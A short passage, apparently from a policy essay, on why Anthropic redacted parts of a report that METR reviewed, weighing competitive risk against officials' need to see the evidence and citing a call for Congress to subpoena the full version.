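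The same competition partly explains the secrecy. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. This argument is serious because publishing the details might increase the risk that disclosure is meant to reduce. It applies much less to officials, who could read the evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report and urges Congress to subpoena the full version.
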